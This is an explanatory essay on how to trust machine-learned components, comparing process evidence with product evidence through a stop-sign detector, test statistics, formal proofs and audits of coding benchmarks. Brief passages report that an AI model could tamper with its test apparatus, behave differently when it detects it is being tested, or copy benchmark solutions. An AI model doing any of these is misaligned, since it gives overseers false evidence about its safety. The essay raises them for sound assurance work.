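# Process rigor and product correctness as grounds for trusting learned components

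## Process evidence and product evidence

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a program that finds stop signs, engineers collect photographs, label the ones that contain a stop sign, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers match the labels. Nobody writes down a rule for what a stop sign looks like. When part of a larger system gets its behaviour from this kind of training, that part is called a learned component. Cars use learned components to find lanes and pedestrians, and aviation regulators are working out how to certify aircraft that contain them.

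Before such a component goes into a machine that can injure people, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough, and on what grounds. Engineers call supplying those grounds assurance. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines assurance as justified confidence that people can rely on a product or service. The justification can come from process evidence or product evidence. Process evidence shows how people developed, checked and documented a component, including who labelled the photographs, who reviewed the code and what records they kept. Product evidence shows how the trained model itself behaves, measured against what the system requires of it.

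Process evidence and product evidence both refer back to a safety requirement. Safety engineers start from hazards, the situations in which a system could cause harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each one is, decide how far the design has to reduce the risk, and divide the resulting requirements among the parts of the system. Some requirements include a failure rate. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) reproduces the scale from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, which has four integrity levels. A safety function that acts on demand may fail between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100 at level 1, and between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 time in 100,000 at level 4. For software, the level also sets how demanding the development process must be, and people have long disputed whether following that process achieves the required failure rate.

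The algorithm learns from a training set, and developers tune the model with a validation set. They keep the test set out of the whole procedure until the end, when they use it to measure the finished model. They do this because a model can do very well on the photographs used in its training and badly on new ones.

### A stop-sign detector

For example, a stop-sign detector that uses a car's front camera might be required to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 signs in its operating domain, the range of conditions in which it has to work. That domain might be public roads in one country, by day and night, in rain but not in snow.

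The requirement is not yet precise. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a similar example, "detect a pedestrian in the road". Engineers still have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how well hidden the system should still find one, and how many errors in a row it can tolerate before it does something unsafe. They must also decide how to treat a stop sign half hidden by a branch, or one that the detector finds in one video frame and loses in the next. Here, the unit is one approach to one sign, and a miss is an approach on which the detector has reported nothing by the time the car is 50 metres from the sign.

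Write *D* for all approaches to a stop sign within the operating domain, and *P(x)* for the probability of approach *x* in real driving. The detector meets its requirement if

$$\frac{\sum_{x \in D,\; x\ \text{detected}} P(x)}{\sum_{x \in D} P(x)} \;\ge\; 0.999$$

This is Burton's acceptance criterion applied to stop signs. It tolerates misses up to a set rate, so a detector that satisfies it will still miss some signs. It also weights each approach to a sign by how often it occurs, but as Burton notes, no one can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as driving. Engineers can instead calculate a measured failure rate, the fraction of test approaches in which the detector misses the sign. This rate is a proxy for the quantity in the formula, and it treats every tested approach as equally likely.

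### What "correct" can mean

People who call a model correct may mean that it passed its tests. If a detector misses 8 of the 10,000 approaches in its test set, that is a fact about those 10,000 approaches.

They may mean that the model meets its stated requirement throughout the operating domain. This is product correctness, and it extends to approaches that nobody has photographed. Suppose the test set contains hardly any approaches on rainy nights, and on rainy nights the detector misses 1 sign in 50. If such nights make up a tenth of real approaches, those misses alone come to 2 in 1,000 and the detector fails its requirement, with its good test result intact. (This is quite apart from whether 10,000 approaches are enough.)

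They may instead mean that the requirement itself is right. A detector could satisfy the formula by keeping its misses within 1 in 1,000, but the result would still be dangerous if nearly all of them occurred at a single junction where low sun strikes the sign every morning. The threshold of 50 metres might also be too short for a loaded van on a wet road, and then no amount of testing against it would help.

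Agogino and colleagues combine the last two meanings. They count a model as correct when it meets its allocated, validated requirements, where validation means confirming that the requirements are complete and express what the system needs. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly separate the two in *Software Safety Arguments*, an earlier University of York paper on conventional software. They ask for validation (the requirements are complete and accurate), satisfaction (the software meets them) and traceability (each requirement can be followed through development). Product correctness corresponds to what they call satisfaction. Traceability is difficult for a detector because the detailed version of "find stop signs" exists only as a set of labelled photographs. Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot readily trace requirements into such data for perception tasks.

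### The swap test

Process evidence and product evidence are easier to define than to tell apart. Even a report full of accuracy figures can be process evidence. A simple test, called the swap test here, helps to distinguish them, though it isn't part of any standard.

The detector came out of a training pipeline, which consists of the data, code, settings and selection steps that produce a trained model. Running the same pipeline again can give a different model, because training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. If the evidence could not change when someone replaced the detector with another from the same pipeline and gathered the evidence again, then it doesn't distinguish this detector from the others, and it is evidence about the pipeline.

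Product evidence must both depend on the particular trained model and concern behaviour that the requirement demands. The checksum of the model file meets only the first condition, because it changes with every training run but is unrelated to how the model handles stop signs.

| Evidence | Could a swap change it? | Is it about required behaviour? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the training data | No | No | Process |
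| Review of the training code | No | No | Process |
| Training-loss curve | Yes | No | Process |
| Accuracy on held-out data | Yes | If it counts missed signs | Product, on that condition |
| Average accuracy over ten training runs | No | Yes, for the pipeline's models on average | Process |
| Robustness proof | Yes | If the requirement includes robustness | Product, for that part |
| Field record of the previous version | No | Yes, for a different model | Product for the old version only |

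An audit may find that 2% of the labels are wrong, and a review may find a step that mirrors every image, so that the model trains on back-to-front lettering. Both findings hold for every model from that pipeline. A data audit belongs with process evidence because it gives the same result for two detectors trained on the same excellent photographs, even though they can still differ on rainy nights. The word "process" is imperfect here, since the audit inspects a thing and not anybody's conduct. Agogino and colleagues lean toward separating data from process. They treat the data as instances of the requirements and list properties it should have, including representativeness, completeness and accuracy.

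Unlike the other process evidence, the training-loss curve changes when one trained model is swapped for another, because each run produces its own curve. Loss is the number that the training algorithm is designed to reduce, and an engineer can use the curve to spot a run that went wrong. But the curve measures loss on training photographs, not the rate of missed signs on new roads, so it is still evidence about how the model was made.

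Accuracy on held-out data is usually a clear example of product evidence, but it can mislead. Suppose the test set holds 100,000 images and 2,000 of them contain a stop sign. A program that always answers "no sign" scores 98% while missing every sign. The requirement is about missed signs, so only the miss rate shows whether the program meets it. Burton similarly objects that the usual benchmark metrics hide the difference between errors in a single summary score, even though missing a real object can matter more than reporting one that isn't there and may be harder for later processing to catch.

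The average over ten runs consists entirely of test results, but it would be the same whichever of the ten detectors was installed. If nine of them miss 0.5 signs per 1,000 and the tenth misses 3.5, the average is 0.8, which is comfortably within the requirement, but the car may contain the tenth. The ten separate results are evidence about the installed model if the developers record which one belongs to it.

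A robustness proof shows mathematically that a model's answer stays the same for every input within some small distance of a given one. Agogino and colleagues describe software that produces such proofs for neural networks. Each proof depends on the model's exact parameters, so it might not hold for another model from the same training process. Burton lists robustness to small changes, such as sensor noise or a shift in lighting, among the properties a requirement may include. If the detector's requirement includes it, the proof is product evidence for that clause, at the images the engineers chose. The proof is much weaker evidence about the miss rate, because if the detector overlooks the sign in one of those images, the proof shows only that it also overlooks the sign in every image within that small distance.

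Suppose the previous version passed 400,000 stop signs in service and missed 90. This is very good product evidence about that version. But the developers have since added photographs and retrained the model, and the record would be the same whichever new model they put in the car. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same problem for much larger models. Google DeepMind had argued from test results that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers object that frontier models change continually between major releases, and that without controlled changes and repeated tests, evidence for version X gives no guarantee for version X+δ.

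Field data can be product evidence if the new model itself generates them. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the performance of learned components situation by situation, describes components that run in shadow mode, meaning that they operate in the field but their outputs have no safety-relevant effect on the system. For a shadow-mode record of the new detector's misses, the answer to both questions is yes.

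### Two uses of process evidence

Habli and colleagues distinguish process assurance, which is confidence in the rigour of the process followed, from product assurance, which is confidence in the behaviour of the product. They describe two different ways engineers use process evidence and are sceptical about only one.

One use of process evidence is to predict product quality. If the photographs were clean, the code had two reviewers, and the team was experienced, then the detector is probably good. Habli and colleagues see "a large inductive gap" between the quality of a development process and a required failure rate, because good tools and methods do not necessarily produce that rate. They ask whether a good process reliably leads to a good product, and cite other safety engineers who doubt it.

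The other use of process evidence is to show that a piece of product evidence can be trusted. Weaver and colleagues call this backing evidence. For a set of tests, Habli and colleagues ask whether the testing team was independent of the designers, whether it generated, ran and analysed the test cases systematically, and whether a reader can trace each safety requirement to the tests that cover it. Proofs also need backing evidence, since people make mistakes in proofs just as they do in code. For the stop-sign detector, backing evidence would include records showing that no test photograph got into the training set and that the model file in the car is the one the engineers tested.

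Process evidence can support test results or predict how well a component will perform, and these two uses lead to different conclusions when the results are bad. Suppose the detector does badly, missing 5 test signs in every 1,000. If strong process records are used to support that figure, they make it more believable and the detector's prospects worse. If the same records are used as a prediction, they still count in the detector's favour, which conflicts with the measurement. Without test results, the prediction is as strong or weak as before, but there are no results for the records to support.

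The two purposes are easily confused because one document can serve both. The log showing that training and test photographs stayed apart is close to indispensable as backing for the test results, because without it the miss rate might reflect signs that the model had already trained on. But it is a weak predictor of a good detector, since a team can keep its data perfectly separate and still train a poor one. A reviewer who insists on the log because the tests depend on it, and later counts it as a reason to expect a good detector, has used one fact twice and overrated it the second time.

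*Representing process characteristics to increase confidence in assurance case arguments* makes the same distinction between direct evidence, which supports the main argument, and backing evidence, which shows that other evidence is reliable. It describes both as necessary but warns that adding backing evidence makes an assurance argument larger and harder to understand.

The review of DeepMind's safety case shows what is missing when a safety case has no process evidence. Two of its complaints are about backing. The developer gave no assurance that the tested and deployed versions were the same, or that the test apparatus was sound and the model had not tampered with it (a model deployed inside the company could have access to the test code). Another complaint, about governance, fits neither use. It concerns whether the organisation will keep up its oversight under commercial pressure, which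 neither a test of the model nor a record of its training can settle.

### Where published classifications draw the line

Weaver and colleagues sort evidence by its role in an argument. Direct evidence shows that the software meets a safety goal. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound. Their examples are configuration control, which ties a result to the software as delivered, and staff competence. Reinforcement evidence allows engineers to extend the direct evidence to a more demanding goal than it could support alone. They also grade evidence by relevance and coverage. Relevance is how directly the evidence addresses the goal, which is close to the behaviour question. Coverage is how much of the goal it addresses, and they note that two items covering half a goal each do not necessarily cover all of it.

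Weaver and colleagues deliberately left prediction out of this scheme because they wanted an alternative to standards that infer safety from the process prescribed for an integrity level. Instead of integrity levels, they recommend at least two independent items of evidence for any safety-critical goal.

Weaver and colleagues' classification conflicts with the swap test over field records. They call reinforcement evidence "product-based", and their example is historical data on how current systems have performed in service. The two classifications agree for the system that produced the data but not for its successor, whose behaviour could change without altering the record. Weaver and colleagues were writing about conventional software, where a new release often keeps most of the old code, so that code's history is still relevant. But retraining can change every parameter in a model at once.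 For a retrained detector, the old record is better treated as a track record for the developers and their methods, and used for prediction, as process evidence is.

Burton's four categories, which are specific to machine learning, are direct measurement of the failure rate, evaluation of the model's insufficiencies, operation-time measures and design-time measures. Measuring the failure rate is product evidence, and so is most evaluation of insufficiencies, since it covers how errors cluster, which conditions trigger them and how robust the model is. But Burton also includes introspective measures in this second category, such as heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced an answer, and grants that these may not directly measure the properties that lead to errors. They would fail the behaviour question, and Burton values them as support for other analyses.

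Operation-time measures catch errors while the system runs. For example, a plausibility check can fill in a stop sign when the detector loses it for a frame or two. Burton rates such measures by the proportion of the model's errors they catch, so replacing the model can change the rating even if the check stays the same. The check works well on a detector that misses signs only briefly, but not at all on a related detector that misses certain signs for the entire approach.

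Design-time measures, such as better criteria for choosing training data, are Burton's process evidence. He requires the failure-rate measurements and the evaluation of insufficiencies to confirm that these measures worked. Together, the evidence supports a conclusion about the real failure rate by induction, which involves what he calls a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible. He has no category for backing evidence, but he does require an argument that the methods measure accurately and that the properties they measure correlate with the failures that matter.

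Agogino and colleagues do not separate process evidence from product evidence. They define evidence as artefacts from a component's lifecycle, together with checkable statements that "directly or indirectly" confirm that it meets its requirements. They group the evidence under operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. Coverage statistics for the training photographs appear in the same list as error measurements on the finished model, and both contribute to assurance. *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (Standish, 2020), a thesis on British military software, similarly lists thirteen types of potential evidence for airborne systems, from testing and service history to staff competence. Standish includes this range because a regulator who accepts only process-based evidence may rule out some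 technical solutions.

The NASA list covers backing evidence only in part. It calls for confirmation that training did not use the test data, which is a clear example of backing evidence. But it describes configuration management and quality assurance as paramount and then leaves them out of its scope, so it has no separate entry for the records that tie a test result to the model actually installed.

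## What testing and proof can show about a trained model

A detector that misses 8 of its 10,000 test approaches has a measured miss rate of 0.8 in 1,000, which is within the requirement, but the result may be luck. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 misses 10 signs on average in a run of 10,000, and in about a third of such runs it misses 8 or fewer. Using the score as evidence about untested approaches therefore requires stating how much testing would make luck an unlikely explanation. An exact formula gives that number, but it depends on conditions that are much harder to check than the arithmetic.

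### How many tests a claim needs

The arithmetic is simplest when the detector misses nothing. Suppose its true miss rate is *p* or worse. On each approach it then finds the sign with probability at most 1 − *p*. If the approaches are independent of one another, the probability that it finds *n* signs in a row is at most 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. Engineers choose a confidence level *C* and make *n* large enough that such a detector would rarely get through:

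$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For the stop-sign detector, *p* is 0.001. At 95% confidence, it must complete 2,995 approaches without a miss, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = −2.9957 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995. At 95% confidence, 3 divided by *p* approximates the required number.

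| Claimed miss rate, at most | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

The confidence level matters a good deal. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on self-driving cars, that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, a detector exactly at the limit passes half the time.

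The 95% describes the test procedure. A detector with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would complete the run without a miss at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the detector in the car has a 95% chance of meeting its requirement. To estimate that chance, an engineer would also have to judge how likely the detector was to meet the requirement before testing, and process evidence could inform that judgement.

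A test that allows no misses also fails many good detectors. One that misses only 0.5 signs per 1,000, half the permitted rate, has just a 22% chance of completing 2,995 approaches without a miss. Engineers can tolerate some misses if they test more. Kalra and Paddock give a version of the formula that allows for failures, under which a detector that misses one sign needs about 4,740 approaches to support the same claim, and one that misses 8 needs roughly 14,400. In a test of 10,000 approaches, the detector may miss at most 4 signs. With 8 misses in that test, it would not meet the 95% standard, although its measured rate would be below the limit.

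All of these figures concern the average over the whole operating domain. Suppose the 2,995 clean approaches include only 60 on rainy nights. Solving the formula for *p* gives the highest miss rate that a clean run of *n* tests cannot rule out:

$$p = 1-(1-C)^{1/n}$$

With *n* = 60 this is about 4.9%, nearly fifty times the limit. A detector that misses 1 sign in 50 on rainy nights would have a 30% chance of completing those 60 approaches without a miss. If rainy nights made up a tenth of the test, as they do of real driving in this example, there would be about 300 such approaches and that chance would drop to around 0.2%.

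If the requirement has to hold on rainy nights taken separately, the engineers need another 2,995 approaches on rainy nights, and the same number for every other condition they want to treat separately. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and three sizes of sign make 36 combinations, which require nearly 108,000 approaches. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, work with a stop-sign recogniser of this kind and consider it infeasible to test on data that cover every real situation. They recommend a monitor that restricts the component's output at run time on inputs the tests did not cover.

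### Rates that testing cannot reach

Some systems have to fail far less often than a stop-sign detector. Designers of the most critical ones, such as aircraft flight controls, may aim for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. With hours in place of approaches, the formula requires about 3 billion failure-free hours for 95% confidence, which would take one copy of the system about 342,000 years.

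Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, described the problem for conventional software. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure is more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than 10 copies. Littlewood and Strigini took up the problem at about the same time in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that a similar requirement had prompted their work, a demand for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour or per cycle.

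Butler and Finelli rejected two ways around the problem. One is to test a program, repair each fault as it appears, and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to less than 0.001 after six. But a flight control system that reads its inputs ten times a second needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. This extrapolation is even less reliable for a learned component, because each repair means retraining the whole model.

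Engineers can also install several separately written versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But that independence must also be tested. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. If simultaneous failures actually occurred once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one.

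Learned components have the same difficulty. Suppose two stop-sign detectors each miss 1 sign in 100 on rainy nights and none at other times. If a tenth of approaches happen on rainy nights, each detector misses 1 sign in 1,000 overall, and an engineer who assumed independence would expect both to miss the same sign once in a million approaches. Even if only the weather links their errors, both miss the same sign once in 100,000 approaches.

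Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either settle for a failure rate that tests can reach or give up measuring it by experiment, and they find neither option appealing. Their argument is about very small failure rates, and testing is much more useful at larger ones. Kalra and Paddock give figures for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour with a fleet of 100 cars. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars do no worse on those measures.

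On this scale the stop-sign requirement is easy to test. Even showing a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 approaches without a failure, is conceivable for a carmaker whose previous detector encountered 400,000 signs in service. For a detector like this one, the quality of the tests is a bigger obstacle than their number.

### What has to be true of the tests

The formula holds only if the test approaches come from real driving in realistic proportions, are independent of each other, and have correct labels. The model must also stay the same throughout, and nobody can have used the test set to tune or select it. Any of these conditions can fail while the test report still shows 2,995 approaches and no misses.

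Video frames are often not independent trials, because neighbouring frames show the same sign in the same light and the detector tends to find it in all of them or none. If the camera records about 30 frames on each approach, 2,995 successful frames come from only about 100 approaches. Even with no misses, 100 approaches are consistent with a miss rate of 3%.

Labelling errors can hide misses. Suppose the drive actually passed 3,003 signs, and the labellers and the detector overlooked the same eight, which were small, dark or half covered by a branch. Nobody counts these as misses because the test data contain no record of them, so the measured miss rate is zero when the true rate is 2.7 per 1,000. The risk is greatest if the labellers start from the detector's own output.

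The model may change during testing. If the engineers retrain it after 2,000 clean approaches and continue counting to 2,995, only the last 995 approaches are evidence about the retrained model, and they support a limit of 3 in 1,000 on its failure rate.

Reuse of the test set is harder to avoid because it follows from ordinary good practice. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a process in which a team whose model fails its tests goes back to collect more data or train again. The old test results then influence the new model. The number of attempts matters even when the test data is fresh. If a team tries 20 detectors, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and tests each one on a fresh set of 2,995 approaches, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no misses. If the team uses the same set every time and retrains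 until the misses on it disappear, the final result shows only that the detector can handle those approaches.

Unrealistic proportions can bias the result either way. Too few rainy nights make the detector look more reliable than it is, and too many hard cases, which engineers may include deliberately, make it look less reliable. Sahu and Carlan define a good test as one likely to expose a defect. They added kinds of images that a German collection of traffic-sign images lacked, and the measured performance fell, as they intended. But a team can't use a set full of difficult images to estimate how often the detector fails on ordinary roads, so it may need one set for finding faults and another for measuring the failure rate.

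If a language model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, its test answers are not a sample of its behaviour in use, however realistic the questions are.

More testing by the same method repeats these errors. To find them, a reviewer needs backing evidence, such as a log that links each frame to an approach, the cases on which two labellers disagreed, the model's checksum at the start and end of the test, and the number of models the team tried on the test set. Teams can easily leave out the last item, since models that failed the test seem irrelevant to the one that passed.

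### Two coding benchmarks under audit

Developers of language models that write software have met several of these problems in public. They compare their models on benchmarks, shared sets of test tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a fault report in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and succeeds if its own repair passes tests that it does not see.

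OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In one task, the hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

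Those faults lower the scores, but OpenAI also found that models could recall some of the tasks, which raises them. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. For one task, Google's model needed only the identifier to give the corrected code with its line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about the same as the improvement in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels it "Flawed".

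Asking a model to recite the solutions to test tasks provides useful backing evidence. The answers could change with a different model, but they concern what the model saw in training rather than how well it repairs code. A developer's record that the test tasks were excluded can be wrong without anyone knowing, whereas a model that recites a solution has almost certainly seen it. However, a model that fails to recite a solution may still have trained on it.

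The benchmark's history also shows that backing evidence can itself be flawed. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Although this process was careful by most standards, dozens of faulty tasks still got through.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed. Tests that reject correct work will show up there, but tests that accept faulty work would mostly be among the other 362 tasks. A team checking the stop-sign labels would make the same mistake if it re-examined only the approaches on which the detector seemed to miss a sign. It would remove false misses but never find false successes, so its reported miss rate would fall after every round of checking.

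OpenAI had advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Software engineers judged 249 of them broken, and AI agents under human supervision judged 200 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

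Here the engineers did find tests that let incomplete repairs through. This was the fault they chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the review by agents. OpenAI does not say so, but its totals imply that at least 105 of the passes were on tasks the engineers considered broken, because a pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks and the engineers counted only 482 as sound. Some of those repairs may have been good, but the score does not distinguish them from lucky guesses, incomplete work or copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

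OpenAI has an interest in the outcome of its audit because the benchmark measures its own products, although it published examples that count against its own models. It also uses such scores in decisions about safety and release, and acknowledges that flawed evaluations can distort safety cases.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, while testing covers only a finite sample. Formal verification uses mathematics, usually with the help of software, to prove that a program has a stated property. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) gives soundness as the basic requirement for such a method, meaning that any property the tool establishes holds when the program runs. To verify a neural network, engineers supply the trained model, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs must have across that range.

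For example, a toy network might take a single input, the brightness *a* of an image patch. One hidden unit calculates *u* = max(0, *a*), another calculates *v* = max(0, *a* − 0.1), and the network reports a sign if *u* − *v* is above zero. The engineers want to prove that it reports a sign for every brightness from 0.46 to 0.54. Over that range, *u* lies between 0.46 and 0.54, and *v* lies between 0.36 and 0.44. The difference is therefore at least 0.46 − 0.44 = 0.02, so the network reports a sign for every brightness in the range.

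If the range widens to 0.4 to 0.6, the same reasoning shows that *u* is at least 0.4 and *v* is at most 0.5. The difference could then be as low as −0.1, so the proof fails. Yet the network reports a sign across the whole range, because *u* − *v* is always exactly 0.1. The separate ranges for *u* and *v* omit the fact that the two rise and fall together. Urban and Miné call a result like this a false alarm. It can occur because the method allows for more behaviours than the program has, which ensures that whatever holds for all of them also holds for the program.

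The engineers can make this proof work by cutting the range into four equal pieces and proving each one. The smallest possible difference in each piece is then 0.05. But cutting each range into four for a network with ten inputs produces more than a million pieces, and a camera image has thousands of pixels. Practical tools use tighter approximations and split more selectively, but a larger network or a wider range still generally means more computation or more false alarms. In 2021, Urban and Miné described research on verifying machine learning as "extremely limited", while an established tool for conventional aircraft software could analyse programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

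For the stop-sign detector, the larger obstacle is defining the range of inputs. Nobody can define a mathematical set of every image a camera might record of a stop sign on a rainy night. A robustness proof avoids this difficulty by covering only small changes to one photograph, but a raindrop on the lens can change the image by much more. Proving robustness around all 2,995 test images also doesn't increase the number of tests in the formula, because the slightly altered images don't come from new approaches to a stop sign on the road.

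Proof works better when a component has a few inputs with physical meanings. Urban and Miné mention networks that approximate aircraft collision-avoidance systems. For a network whose inputs were the distance, speed and direction of another aircraft, engineers might prove that it never orders a turn when the other aircraft is far away and moving further off. The proof would cover every such combination of inputs, which no number of test flights could do. But it would not rule out a turn in the wrong direction when the other aircraft was close.

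The guarantee also depends on what the tool analysed. Urban and Miné point out that some tools are sound only for exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round their results, and that a tool should state such limits openly. Similarly, under DO-178C, the software standard for aircraft, verification of a program's source code does not count for the machine code that runs on the aircraft unless the translation between them is certified too. If a carmaker rounds a detector's parameters to run it on a cheaper chip, a proof about the original model may not hold for the rounded one. The engineers then have to prove the property again on the version in the car, or show that the rounding cannot change the result.

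## Why conventional software is trusted by its development process

Airliners rely on software whose required failure rate is too low to measure before the software enters service. Most of this software is conventional, meaning that people wrote its instructions by hand. Regulators accept it largely because its developers followed and documented a demanding process. In the car with the stop-sign detector, the code that applies the brakes once the detector reports a sign would be conventional software.

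### The argument behind process standards

The standards for such software leave much of their reasoning implicit. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Testing before release cannot show that software fails as rarely as the most critical systems require.
2. Software fails because people make mistakes when they specify, design and code it.
3. Activities such as reviews, coding rules and systematic tests prevent or remove those mistakes.
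4. The stricter activities of a higher integrity level remove more of them.
5. Therefore, software developed to a higher integrity level fails dangerously less often.

The premise about testing has the strongest support. Butler and Finelli's calculations for flight controls support it, and Habli and colleagues report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. In the conference slides *Issues in Safety Assurance*, Thomas (2003) doubts that even "heroic amounts of testing" would show a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour at 99% confidence.

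Long tests can also mislead. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object that the usual formula assumes the same chance of failure on every run. A program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter and fails when it overflows will work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

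Software failures come from human mistakes, almost by definition. Software does not wear out. If it fails for a particular input and internal state, it will fail whenever they recur, because somebody made an error in the requirements, the design or the code. Safety engineers call these failures systematic and contrast them with random hardware failures, such as corroded metal and broken wires, for which engineers have data on frequency.

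Failure rates are still meaningful for software despite this distinction. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019), a study of railway signalling, points out that operators can't predict when a hidden software fault will be triggered, any more than they can predict when a component will break. But they can count both kinds of failure per hour of service.

Some of the mistakes happen before any programmer starts work. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, cite evidence suggesting that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty code. If the brake code is required to start braking 20 metres from the sign, but a loaded van needs 40 metres to stop, the van will stop too late even if the coding process is flawless.

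### Integrity levels in DO-178C and IEC 61508

Developers of civil aircraft software can show that it complies with airworthiness rules by following DO-178C. First, a safety assessment of the aircraft system, which is outside the scope of the standard, establishes what would happen if a software component failed. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes the resulting levels, which run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it would kill several people. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how independent the people checking them must be.

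One objective is to review the software requirements. Another is to reach a set degree of structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. Developers can propose other ways of meeting an objective if the certifiers agree. Graydon and Holloway note that none of the objectives directly measures how the software contributes to safety, or even whether it is correct.

Under IEC 61508, the integrity level of a safety function determines which development techniques the standard's tables advise against, recommend or highly recommend. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique must justify the omission to their assessor. A message in the mailing-list thread *What do we know about software reliability?* explains that software itself receives a non-numerical grade called systematic capability. Software with capability 3 can implement a level 3 function, and developers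 can claim a higher capability if they used more of the listed techniques. The grade is evidence about the development process because it does not depend on how the finished program behaves.

According to Daniels and Tudor, DO-178C includes a warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Safety engineers therefore can't derive reliability figures from software levels and use them like hardware failure rates. IEC 61508, by contrast, pairs its levels with failure rates. For a function that works continuously, level 1 corresponds to one dangerous failure per 100,000 to one million hours, and level 4 to one per 100 million to one billion hours.

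According to Bishop's *SILs and Software* (2005), Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced safety integrity levels (SILs) because engineers thought they could not treat software failures probabilistically and needed an alternative to a numerical failure rate. IEC 61508 later assigned failure rates to the levels. Bishop finds no technical basis for linking the standard's recommended techniques to those rates, and says that people abuse the standard by treating compliance as enough to claim the rate.

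European railway standards use the same levels and have a similar problem. According to Short, one of them excludes systematic failures from the calculation that shows whether a system has met its numerical target. Another prescribes the same software measures for levels 3 and 4, so those measures can hardly explain the tenfold difference between the two levels' target failure rates.

The warning in DO-178C avoids a claim that nobody could defend, but the claim that level A software is more dependable than level C software still stands. If level A software were no more dependable, its extra objectives would be wasted effort.

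### Whether the activities remove mistakes

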